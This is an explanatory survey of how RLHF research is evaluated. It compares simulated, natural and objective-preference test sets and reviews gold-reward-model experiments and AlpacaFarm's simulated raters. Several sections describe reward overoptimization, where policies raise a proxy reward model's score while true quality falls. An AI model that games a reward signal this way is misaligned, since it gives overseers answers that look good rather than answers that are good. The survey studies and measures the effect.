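# Choosing evaluation benchmarks for RLHF research: simulated, natural and objective-preference test sets

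## What RLHF research tests, and three kinds of test set

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of its answers. People mark the better of two answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward in advance. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful reply, so RLHF estimates one from these comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces the idea to two groups who worked independently in 2011 on learning from preferences between behaviours. Researchers later applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, then to summaries, then to general assistants. RLHF is now one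 of several training stages that developers together call post-training, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers both.

A researcher who changes part of this procedure, for example by using a new loss function or a cheaper source of labels, has to show that the change helped. A prompt such as "write a polite email to my landlord" has no answer key, so the researcher needs a test set, which is a collection of prompts, often with answers, and a source of judgments on those answers. Most of the difficulty is in choosing that source.

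### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an old but clear example of the steps in RLHF. The researchers started from GPT-3, which could continue text but often ignored instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations to get a starting model that at least attempts the task.

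Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36. Each pair, with its prompt and a label for the better answer, is called a preference pair. "Better" only means better than the other answer, and Lambert points out that a pair can still teach the model something when both answers are wrong. He also stresses that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Such data is usually called on-policy, because "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that is learning to act, here the language model.

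The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To turn numbers into predicted choices, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0, it predicts that 73% of choices will go to A, because exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. With equal scores the prediction is 50%, and if A's score is 3 points higher it is 95%. The gap between the scores is the log odds of choosing A over B, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the reward model's target in the same way.

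For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label, so less likely labels produce a higher loss. In the example, the loss is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

The preference a reward model predicts between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Preference data therefore can't determine whether a 2.0 on one prompt is better than a 1.5 on another, so tests of reward models mostly look at the order of answers within a prompt.

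Real preferences fit this formula only loosely. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's textbook, notes that people's preferences drift while they label, depend on framing, and can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices.

The last step is to improve the policy against the reward model. The standard objective is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

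where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy wrote, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the price of moving. For a single answer the charge is β times the log of how much more likely the answer has become. With β at 0.05, an answer that is now twenty times as likely as before pays 0.05 × 3.0, or 0.15 points of reward.

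*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already uses a penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from its starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. With enough optimization against the reward model, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

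Researchers can optimise the policy in several ways, and a test set has to make sense for whichever one they use. The classic method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best policy under the objective above has the form

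policy(y given x) = start(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β × log(policy / start) + β × log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, since it sums over all possible answers. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can minimise on preference pairs directly, by making the preferred answer relatively more likely than it was under the starting model. The policy then contains its own implicit reward model.

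Best-of-n samples n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing any weights. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 1,024 samples by default, while *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 16. Because every candidate comes from the starting model, n controls how far the results can move from that model, as β does in other methods. A smaller n keeps them closer.

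### Evaluator, policy and method

A paper on RLHF may test the evaluator, the trained policy or the training method. The evaluator is the reward model or prompted language model that scores answers, and the training method is the procedure that turned a starting model and some data into the trained policy. It is easy to mistake a result about one of these for a result about another.

Ouyang and colleagues report all three. They measured the evaluator's accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. Their reward models reached 72.4% on labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% on held-out labelers. The training labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so these scores are better than they look.

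For the policy they used the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge, human or otherwise, prefers the policy's answer to that of a fixed reference model. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples, the figure fell to 71%, although InstructGPT had not changed. A win rate depends on the reference model, the prompts and the judge as well as the policy, so a reader learns little from a win rate quoted without them.

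Researchers can make results depend less on a single reference by comparing many models with each other and fitting Bradley-Terry again, this time with one score per model instead of one per answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranks chatbots this way. If two models' scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring model is expected to win about 62% of the time.

To test the training method, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with and without ordinary text prediction mixed into PPO. The addition hardly changed labelers' preferences, but it reduced the losses that RLHF had caused on standard language tasks. A comparison like this needs the same starting model, preference data and judge on both sides, and a fair effort to tune the baseline. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a method that, among other things,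 loosens the KL penalty as training goes on. Its experiments therefore include plain PPO with a retuned penalty coefficient, β, to check whether a looser penalty alone explains the gain. Retuning helped PPO, but PPO still fell short of the new method.

Evidence for a claim about an RLHF method always comes from the policies the method produces, and often depends on a reward model as well, so any problem with either also affects the claim. Dubois and colleagues say explicitly that AlpacaFarm is for comparing methods, not for producing a good model.

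Separating the reward model from the policy lets researchers evaluate the reward model in isolation, which Kaufmann and colleagues count as a benefit. But one score can't stand in for another. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) explain that reward-model training, policy training and evaluation each optimise or measure something different, and nothing in the mathematics forces them to improve together. They call this objective mismatch and attribute it partly to a habit from reinforcement learning, where engineers assume that a model is improving as long as its reward goes up.

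Suppose a reward model orders 90 of 100 stored pairs correctly and makes all ten errors because it gives too much credit to long answers full of caveats. PPO trains the policy towards whatever scores well, so the policy will eventually produce such answers, at a rate that couldn't be predicted from the stored pairs. Nor does a policy's high win rate show that the reward model is good, since the win rate may be due to the starting model, the penalty or a judge that also overrates caveats. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark's scores track best-of-n results closely and PPO results much less so, which is roughly what one would expect if it matters how far training moves the policy from the starting model.

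Researchers can test a language model that picks the better of two answers by checking its picks against known labels. They can also use the same model as a measuring instrument, computing a policy's win rate from its picks, in which case its errors directly affect the win rate.

### Three kinds of test set

In a simulated test set, a model produces the preference labels, or plays the user, in place of people. Sometimes this model is a gold reward model, which is a reward model that researchers treat as the truth during an experiment. Most of the experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* use one, and another experiment repeats the comparison with feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Other simulations, such as AlpacaFarm, use prompted language models to imitate a pool of human raters.

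A natural test set consists of requests that people made for their own reasons, usually with preferences given by those same people. On Chatbot Arena, for example, a public website, visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. Ouyang and colleagues also tested on prompts from real customers, but hired labelers judged the answers. They warn that a labeler who has only the prompt may misread what the customer wanted.

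In an objective-preference test set, a checkable fact decides which answer is better, such as whether the solution to an equation is correct or, in Lambert's example, whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g as the user asked. People may still prefer one answer as a matter of taste, but the labels don't take that into account. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar on this principle in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, keeping only pairs where one answer follows the instruction and the other does not.

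These categories can overlap because they describe different things. "Simulated" describes who gives the label or plays the user, "natural" mostly describes where the prompts come from, and "objective-preference" describes the grounds for the label. A test set of real requests with checkable answers is both natural and objective-preference. If a model labels real requests, the prompts are natural and the labels are simulated.

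For RLHF research, it is better to classify benchmarks by where the prompts come from, where the answers come from, and who or what supplies the label. Chiang and colleagues instead classify them by whether the questions are static or live and whether the verdict rests on ground truth or human preference. Their scheme captures freshness, which matters because old questions leak into training data. But it omits the origin of the answers and groups real human votes with a model's approximation of them, which is the most important distinction to keep in RLHF research.

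| Test set | Prompts | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (evaluation set) | 805 instructions from five public test sets, chosen to resemble requests to a demo chatbot | The policy under test and a fixed reference model | 13 simulated annotators, made by prompting language models |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | Two anonymous models | The vote of the visitor who wrote the prompt |
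| LLMBar-Natural | Instructions from existing human-preference datasets, many of them model-written | Stored pairs from the same datasets, some edited by hand | The researchers' own check of which answer follows the instruction |
| RewardBench 2 | About 70% unseen requests from real chatbot users, the rest from researchers | Mostly stored answers from 20 models | Mostly checks, such as programs that test a constraint and manual verification |

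The second row is the only one where the person who had the need also judges the response. The name in the third row is misleading. Zeng and colleagues called the subset "Natural" because it comes from existing preference data rather than adversarial construction. But its instructions come partly from AlpacaFarm's data, which a language model generated, and the researchers discarded or edited pairs until each had an objectively better answer. By the definitions above, it is an objective-preference set with only a weak claim to being natural.

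RewardBench 2 can reasonably be given both names. However, about a quarter of the set consists of factuality questions, whose labels depend on two language models agreeing that an answer is accurate or inaccurate. Whether an answer is accurate is a matter of fact, but models check it here, so that quarter is also partly simulated.

What a test set can test depends largely on its entry in the answers column. LLMBar and RewardBench 2 store labelled answers, so researchers can count how often any reward model or judge picks correctly, but a new policy plays no part in the test. AlpacaFarm's evaluation set is a list of prompts, so the policy under test writes new answers each time, and a person or a model has to judge them. That suits claims about policies and, with matched training runs, claims about methods. Stored answers are also limited for RLHF because they come from other models, so a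 reward model can judge them well and still have to score answers unlike them once a particular policy starts to change.

### Cost, control and resemblance to use

Simulated labels are far cheaper than human ones. Dubois and colleagues paid $6 for a thousand of them in 2023, about a fiftieth of the human price. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 for human preference data as a smaller one. Chatbot Arena doesn't pay its voters, but it had to offer them free access to more than 50 models, and collecting the first 240,000 votes took from April 2023 to January 2024. A graduate student who wants to compare forty checkpoints trained with a new loss function will not get that many votes from the public. Objective-preference labels fall between simulated and human labels in cost. A program can check a letter constraint for free, but Malik and colleagues verified all 183 of their mathematics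 items by hand.

Simulation also gives researchers control over the truth, in a limited sense. With a gold reward model, they can get the true score of any answer at any point in training, including strange answers that no human rater has seen. But the score is true only by definition, and what holds for the simulated preference may not hold for people. Checkable facts are a firmer standard, because an equation has the same solution whoever labels it. Human votes can't be checked against a higher standard, so if two visitors disagree about a cover letter, both votes go into the data.

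The order reverses for resemblance to real use. Real requests with votes from the people who made them come closest, though a visitor trying out a chatbot may ask for different things than someone at work. Checkable questions cover only part of what people want. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers used their models for, against about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Those figures come from one company's customers in 2022, and the mix has probably shifted since, but people still ask for cover letters, which no program can mark.

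Mixing sources shifts these drawbacks but doesn't remove them. Malik and colleagues got both real prompts and firm labels by cutting about 3,000 candidate prompts to 1,865 through manual verification and filtering. Such a set starts from real use but covers only the parts that pass the filter.

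## Reward models as simulated ground truth

A researcher would have to collect human judgments repeatedly during training to find when overoptimization begins. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing people with a gold reward model. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized policies against those smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored the policies. Most later experiments on overoptimization follow this design.

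### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used the InstructGPT setting, with GPT-3 models first fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, generated pairs of answers to the same prompt. The gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, scored both answers, and the one with the higher score was always labelled "preferred". The researchers made 100,000 labelled pairs and held back 10% for validation.

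They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000 pairs. The proxies' training data included the winner of each pair but not the gold scores, just as ordinary preference data include people's choices but not how strongly they felt.

Next, they optimised the policy only against a proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and PPO in others, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

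### The fitted curves

To describe the rise and fall, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy. They used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, because KL behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

For both methods, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Their values differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Larger proxies have a smaller β, so their gold scores peak later and higher.

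For best-of-n, nobody has to measure the divergence, because it follows from n. Take an answer whose proxy score beats a share u of the starting model's answers. Best-of-n makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before, since any of the n samples could be it and the other n−1 all have to score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n selects gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

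For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so d is about 1.35. For n = 1,000 it is about 5.9 nats. Divergence grows slowly with n, reaching only about 10 nats at n = 60,000.

For example, with invented coefficients α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.25, with a gold score of 1.01. Reaching that peak takes about 430 samples, but the gold score is already 0.85 at n = 16. A researcher whose experiment stopped at n = 16 would see most of the benefit and none of the decline, and might conclude that the proxy was safe to optimise.

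Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, where it still held. They trust the reinforcement-learning formula less near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimise, so a plot of gold score against KL can't show which method is better. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though PPO reached a somewhat higher gold peak. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at a given KL, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings, but anyone who proposes a new penalty should still compare it with plain PPO stopped at its best checkpoint.

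Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold on average, so progress is slower than the proxy score suggests but never reverses.

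Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how often a proxy reward model agreed with a gold model's labels on answers that a policy wrote during PPO. If an answer contained only tokens that were reasonably likely given the proxy's training data, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the run. If an answer contained at least one unlikely token, agreement fell to between 58% and 62%. Answers with unlikely tokens became more common as training went on.

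### Known rewards in control tasks

This design has a firmer ground truth in simulated robotics, where the task's designers wrote the reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. A simulated teacher compares two short clips of behaviour and prefers the one with the higher true reward. The learning algorithm receives only these preferences.

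Earlier work had mostly used a perfect teacher. Lee and colleagues thought this unrealistic and added errors modelled on human ones:

- A noisy teacher chooses at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities.
- A careless teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- A short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one after it, so a step ten places before the end of a clip counts only 35% as much as the last.
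- Other teachers skip a pair when neither clip is any good, or call it a tie when the rewards are close.

Each teacher has only one of these flaws, so researchers can trace a drop in performance to its cause. For the walking tasks, Lee and colleagues report the ratio of the true reward an agent earns after learning from preferences to the true reward an agent earns after training on it directly. A ratio of 0.8 means that the agent that learned from preferences earned a fifth less. Researchers rarely report this ratio for language models, although with a gold model they could compute it by training a policy directly on the gold score.

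The two algorithms tested did fairly well when the labels were correct and often badly with the noisy or careless teacher. Ties and skipped pairs didn't hurt performance in this way, and on the four-legged walking task they even helped more than perfect labels did. An algorithm's results with a perfect teacher therefore poorly predict how it will perform with wrong labels, and the type of imperfection matters as much as the amount.

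### What a free true score makes possible

With either design, researchers can compute the true score at every training step without paying for human labels, so they can measure it often. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) scored their policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run, for a total of about 40,000 gold scores. The same number of human comparisons would have cost about $12,000 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023, roughly $300 per thousand labels. Wolf and colleagues repeated this across four rounds of training and many design choices, with eight random seeds in nearly all cases.

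Researchers have asked whether overoptimization goes away if they repeatedly collect new preferences on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k, provided the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to d. Each further round helps less, because log k grows by 0.69 with the second round and only 0.29 with the fourth.

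Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 410-million-parameter policy. The gap between proxy and gold narrowed over the rounds, and for most methods the gains flattened after the third, which fits the predicted shape. But the formula assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped, and policies trained that way often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The most reliable choice was to restart each round from the original fine-tuned model, with a reward model trained on the pooled preferences from all rounds.

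A simpler explanation for pooling's success may be that it gave the proxies enough training data. Each round added preferences for only 1,000 instructions, and Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. That threshold may not apply to other models, but pooled data would have exceeded it by the third round.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the gold score, which Gao and colleagues had not found. It models optimisation as picking one answer from many whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies at most about σ × √(2 log N) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the gain they support can't exceed that of the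 best of those answers. The KL budget K separately limits the gain to σ × √(2K). The gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K.

In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold scores. Researchers would be unlikely to commission 300,000 human labels just to fit such a curve. If the KL budget isn't the limit, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.83 to 3.55, so a hundred times more data yields about a quarter more improvement.

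Free labels also let researchers compare ways of collecting feedback. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) replaced people with a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The policy was Gemma, a much smaller Google model with 9 billion parameters. The paper's method updates the policy and its own reward model after every batch of 64 choices. It also estimates that reward model's uncertainty and requests feedback on the pair of answers whose outcome is least certain.

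Asghari and colleagues' method needed fewer than 20,000 simulated choices to match the win rate that conventional RLHF reached with 200,000. They also expect their method to match, with a million choices, what conventional RLHF would achieve with a billion. They got this estimate by extending two fitted curves, and testing it would require training the conventional method on a billion choices. The same simulator supplied the training choices and computed the win rates, so even the tenfold result measures how efficiently the method learns the simulator's preferences.

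### From the gold model to people

How much of this carries over to people depends on how well the gold model represents their preferences. One problem is that the gold model has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues say that their setup omits one source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. If labelers reward answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their choices will too. A policy that learns to write such answers then gets a higher gold score, and researchers count that as a success.

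In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give good reason to doubt that agreement with human labels on stored pairs, the usual evidence for a gold model, is enough to validate it. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, with the more upvoted story treated as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label story pairs for training two types of smaller judges, one that gave only a verdict and one that wrote out its reasoning first.

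On stored stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with DPO on freshly written stories. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator. Within a single training run, training with a reasoning judge saved at 79.2% agreement also produced a better policy than training with a later version at 82.3%. The training recipes differed as well as the format, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

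Like any reward model, the gold evaluator can agree with people on stored pairs and still disagree with them on what a policy writes in training. Its 79% agreement was measured on stories by Reddit users, and nobody measured its agreement with people on the policies' stories. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the verdict-only judge's best checkpoint began with the same line. The gold evaluator rated that checkpoint highly, but it compares only two stories at a time, and someone who read twenty might rate the checkpoint lower.

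A further assumption is that the proxy falls short of the gold model the way a real reward model falls short of human preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the usual argument for this. Human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, so experimenters choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. The size difference creates a gap between the two models, but they may still make the same mistakes if they share an architecture or training data. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer.

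| Study | Gold model | Proxy reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 architecture, 6B | GPT-3 architecture, 3M to 3B |
| Wolf and colleagues | AlpacaFarm's reward model, 7B | Pythia, 70M and 160M |
| Dai and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | GPT-2 and two small Llama-type models, 774M to 2.7B |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, size not given | Gemma, 9B |
| Aouad and colleagues | Llama 3.3 Nemotron, 70B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B |
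| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3, 32B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B |

Shared mistakes would make a proxy look more reliable than it is, because the gold score can't reveal an error that both models make. They can also favour one method over another. Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator is a verdict-only Qwen3 model, like the judges that performed better. When they had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare outputs from two of the settings, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with chance. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that part of the advantage came from preferences shared by the gold evaluator and the verdict-only judges.

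In the study by Aouad and colleagues, the gold model and proxies came from different developers, and the gold score still grew with the square root of the divergence, as it had for Gao and colleagues. So the general shape of the early gains probably doesn't depend on shared architecture. A ranking of two closely matched methods is more fragile, and I would want to see it hold under gold models from at least two families.

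Gold labels are also more consistent than human labels. InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with each other, while labels that always favor the response with the higher gold score never conflict. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random, but got noisier results and went back to fixed labels. Asghari and colleagues draw each choice at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities. Aouad and colleagues ran their experiments with both fixed and random labels, and their rule held in both cases.

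But this kind of noise is easy to learn from because it is independent from one label to the next and follows the formula built into the reward model, so it averages out with enough data. More data doesn't help in the same way when people's standards drift or their preferences are circular. When Dai and colleagues corrupted 15% of their gold labels, every method they tested got a lower gold score, although their own still scored highest. Dubois and colleagues found with AlpacaFarm's simulated raters that noise can also affect whether overoptimization appears.

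Unusually, Dai and colleagues tried to check their results outside the gold-model setup. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), modifies PPO to give a low value to tokens that are very unlikely given the reward model's training data. With an 8-billion-parameter gold model, BSPO's gold score kept rising while most rival methods overoptimised. To check this without a gold model, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset with its original labels, then used three methods to train policies against it. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model at two points in training.

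| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO on the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The order matches that in the gold-model experiments. Dai and colleagues describe the outcome as performance under "human evaluation", but the judge was GPT-4o, which they used to emulate people. The check shows that BSPO's advantage doesn't depend on one particular gold model, but it offers no direct evidence about people's preferences, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge vary more than a model's.

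The paper also calls plain PPO's decline severe, but the decline is only four points, and the paper gives no margin of error. BSPO's lead is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

Dai and colleagues say that human evaluation is too expensive for studying overoptimization. They are right about scoring a policy throughout training, but a final check needs far fewer labels. Distinguishing a 46.8% win rate from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 comparisons, which would cost about $600 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid. A researcher could use the gold model to find the interesting checkpoints and then pay people to judge only those.

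## Language models that imitate raters and users

A language model that imitates crowdworkers or customers can misrepresent them, whereas a gold reward model is correct by definition because researchers treat its scores as the true preference. The imitation's value depends on whether it leads researchers to the conclusions they would have reached with people. They can only check this by running at least part of the experiment with both the simulation and people.

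### AlpacaFarm against a human pipeline

Dubois and colleagues ran this kind of double experiment in 2023. Their models are obsolete, but the experiment's design and most awkward result still matter.

Dubois and colleagues tested whether a human pipeline and a simulated one would rank training methods in the same order. Both pipelines began with LLaMA 7B, a Meta model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. The model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions. In the human pipeline, crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair, the researchers trained policies on those choices, and crowdworkers compared each policy's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. In the simulated pipeline, prompted language models replaced the crowdworkers in both choosing the better answers and comparing the policies with Davinci003.

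Each of the 13 simulated annotators is a different prompt to an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003. The prompts vary in their worked examples, output format and number of answer pairs per request. The researchers asked one GPT-4 annotator to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. They shuffled the order of the two answers in each pair because these models tend to favour whichever comes first.

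People differ from each other and are also inconsistent, so the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels at random. Flipping weakens a preference without reversing it. If the annotators would choose answer A 90% of the time, the labels favor it 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time after flipping. The researchers left the flips out when they measured win rates, since uniform noise doesn't change the order of the models.

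Flipping a quarter of the training labels also halved their cost, because it is equivalent to replacing half of them with coin tosses, which are free. Evaluation labels, which were not flipped, cost $12 per thousand. Human labels for the 10,000 training pairs cost $3,000, and each human evaluation of one model on the 805 test instructions cost $242. The simulated annotators can do the same evaluation for about $10. Evaluating forty checkpoints would therefore cost roughly $390 with simulated annotators, compared with $9,700 with human ones.

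Without the flips, the simulated annotators chose the same answer as the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time. Another crowdworker agreed with such a majority 66% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so people are not very predictable on these pairs, and the simulation predicted them almost as well as another person did. Dubois and colleagues dropped a crowdworker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may have been clicking at random, but dropping them may also have slightly raised the simulation's measured agreement with people.

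The table gives win rates against Davinci003 for the main models. Expert iteration fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers.

| Model | Simulated pipeline | Human pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7% | 44.3% |
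| Fine-tuned further on preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Across all the models, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The calculation included models the researchers had not trained, such as GPT-4 at the top and the original LLaMA 7B at the bottom, which almost any judge could rank correctly. Without them the correlation was still high, at 0.94, but it came from only the last six rows of the table, where one neighbouring pair changed places. Six models are too few to show how often a simulator would misrank two closely matched methods.

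Crowdworkers and simulated annotators ranked the two fine-tuned models in opposite order, with crowdworkers preferring the one trained on fewer demonstrations. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gap between the models could be due to chance in both rankings.

In the other reversal, which is harder to dismiss, crowdworkers slightly preferred PPO to ChatGPT, while the simulation put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues don't consider this a major mistake, because nobody would expect a 7-billion-parameter model to beat ChatGPT by much. But this defence doubts the human ranking, which was supposed to be the standard for judging the simulator. They also suggest that PPO did so well with people because people like long answers and the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. But the simulated annotators like long answers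 just as much, choosing the longer one 64% of the time, against 62% for people. Self-preference is a better candidate, because Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favoured answers from the model they ran on, and four of the 13 ran on ChatGPT. PPO's two figures also come from different policies, one trained on human labels and the other on simulated ones.

The researchers separately checked their test instructions against 200 real requests to a public demo of an earlier model. Win rates on the two sets were closely correlated (r² of 0.97). Simulated annotators judged the responses to both sets, so the correlation supports the choice of instructions but doesn't show whether the annotators judge accurately.

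### The annotator that was too consistent

Dubois and colleagues also tried a much simpler simulation, a single GPT-4 prompt that gave nearly the same verdict every time. It agreed with people about as well as the pool of 13 simulated raters did, and agreement with people is the usual check on a simulated rater.

Simulating raters with a single GPT-4 prompt gave a misleading picture of training. With human labels and with AlpacaFarm's noisy labels, win rates rose and then fell as the researchers optimised harder against the reward model. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, they never fell. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO in that simulation, whereas PPO was better with human labels. A researcher who relied on the simulation would have chosen the wrong method and optimised for too long.

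The researchers then trained one PPO policy on each kind of simulated label and had crowdworkers compare both policies with Davinci003. The policy trained on AlpacaFarm's noisy labels won 43% of comparisons, no better than the 44% won by the model it started from. The policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%.

| Source of labels | Agreement with human majority | Disagreement with its own majority | Overoptimization | Human win rate after PPO |
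|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66% | 35% | Yes | 55% |
| 13 annotators with flips | About 57% (calculated) | 43% | Yes | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 10% | No | 50% |

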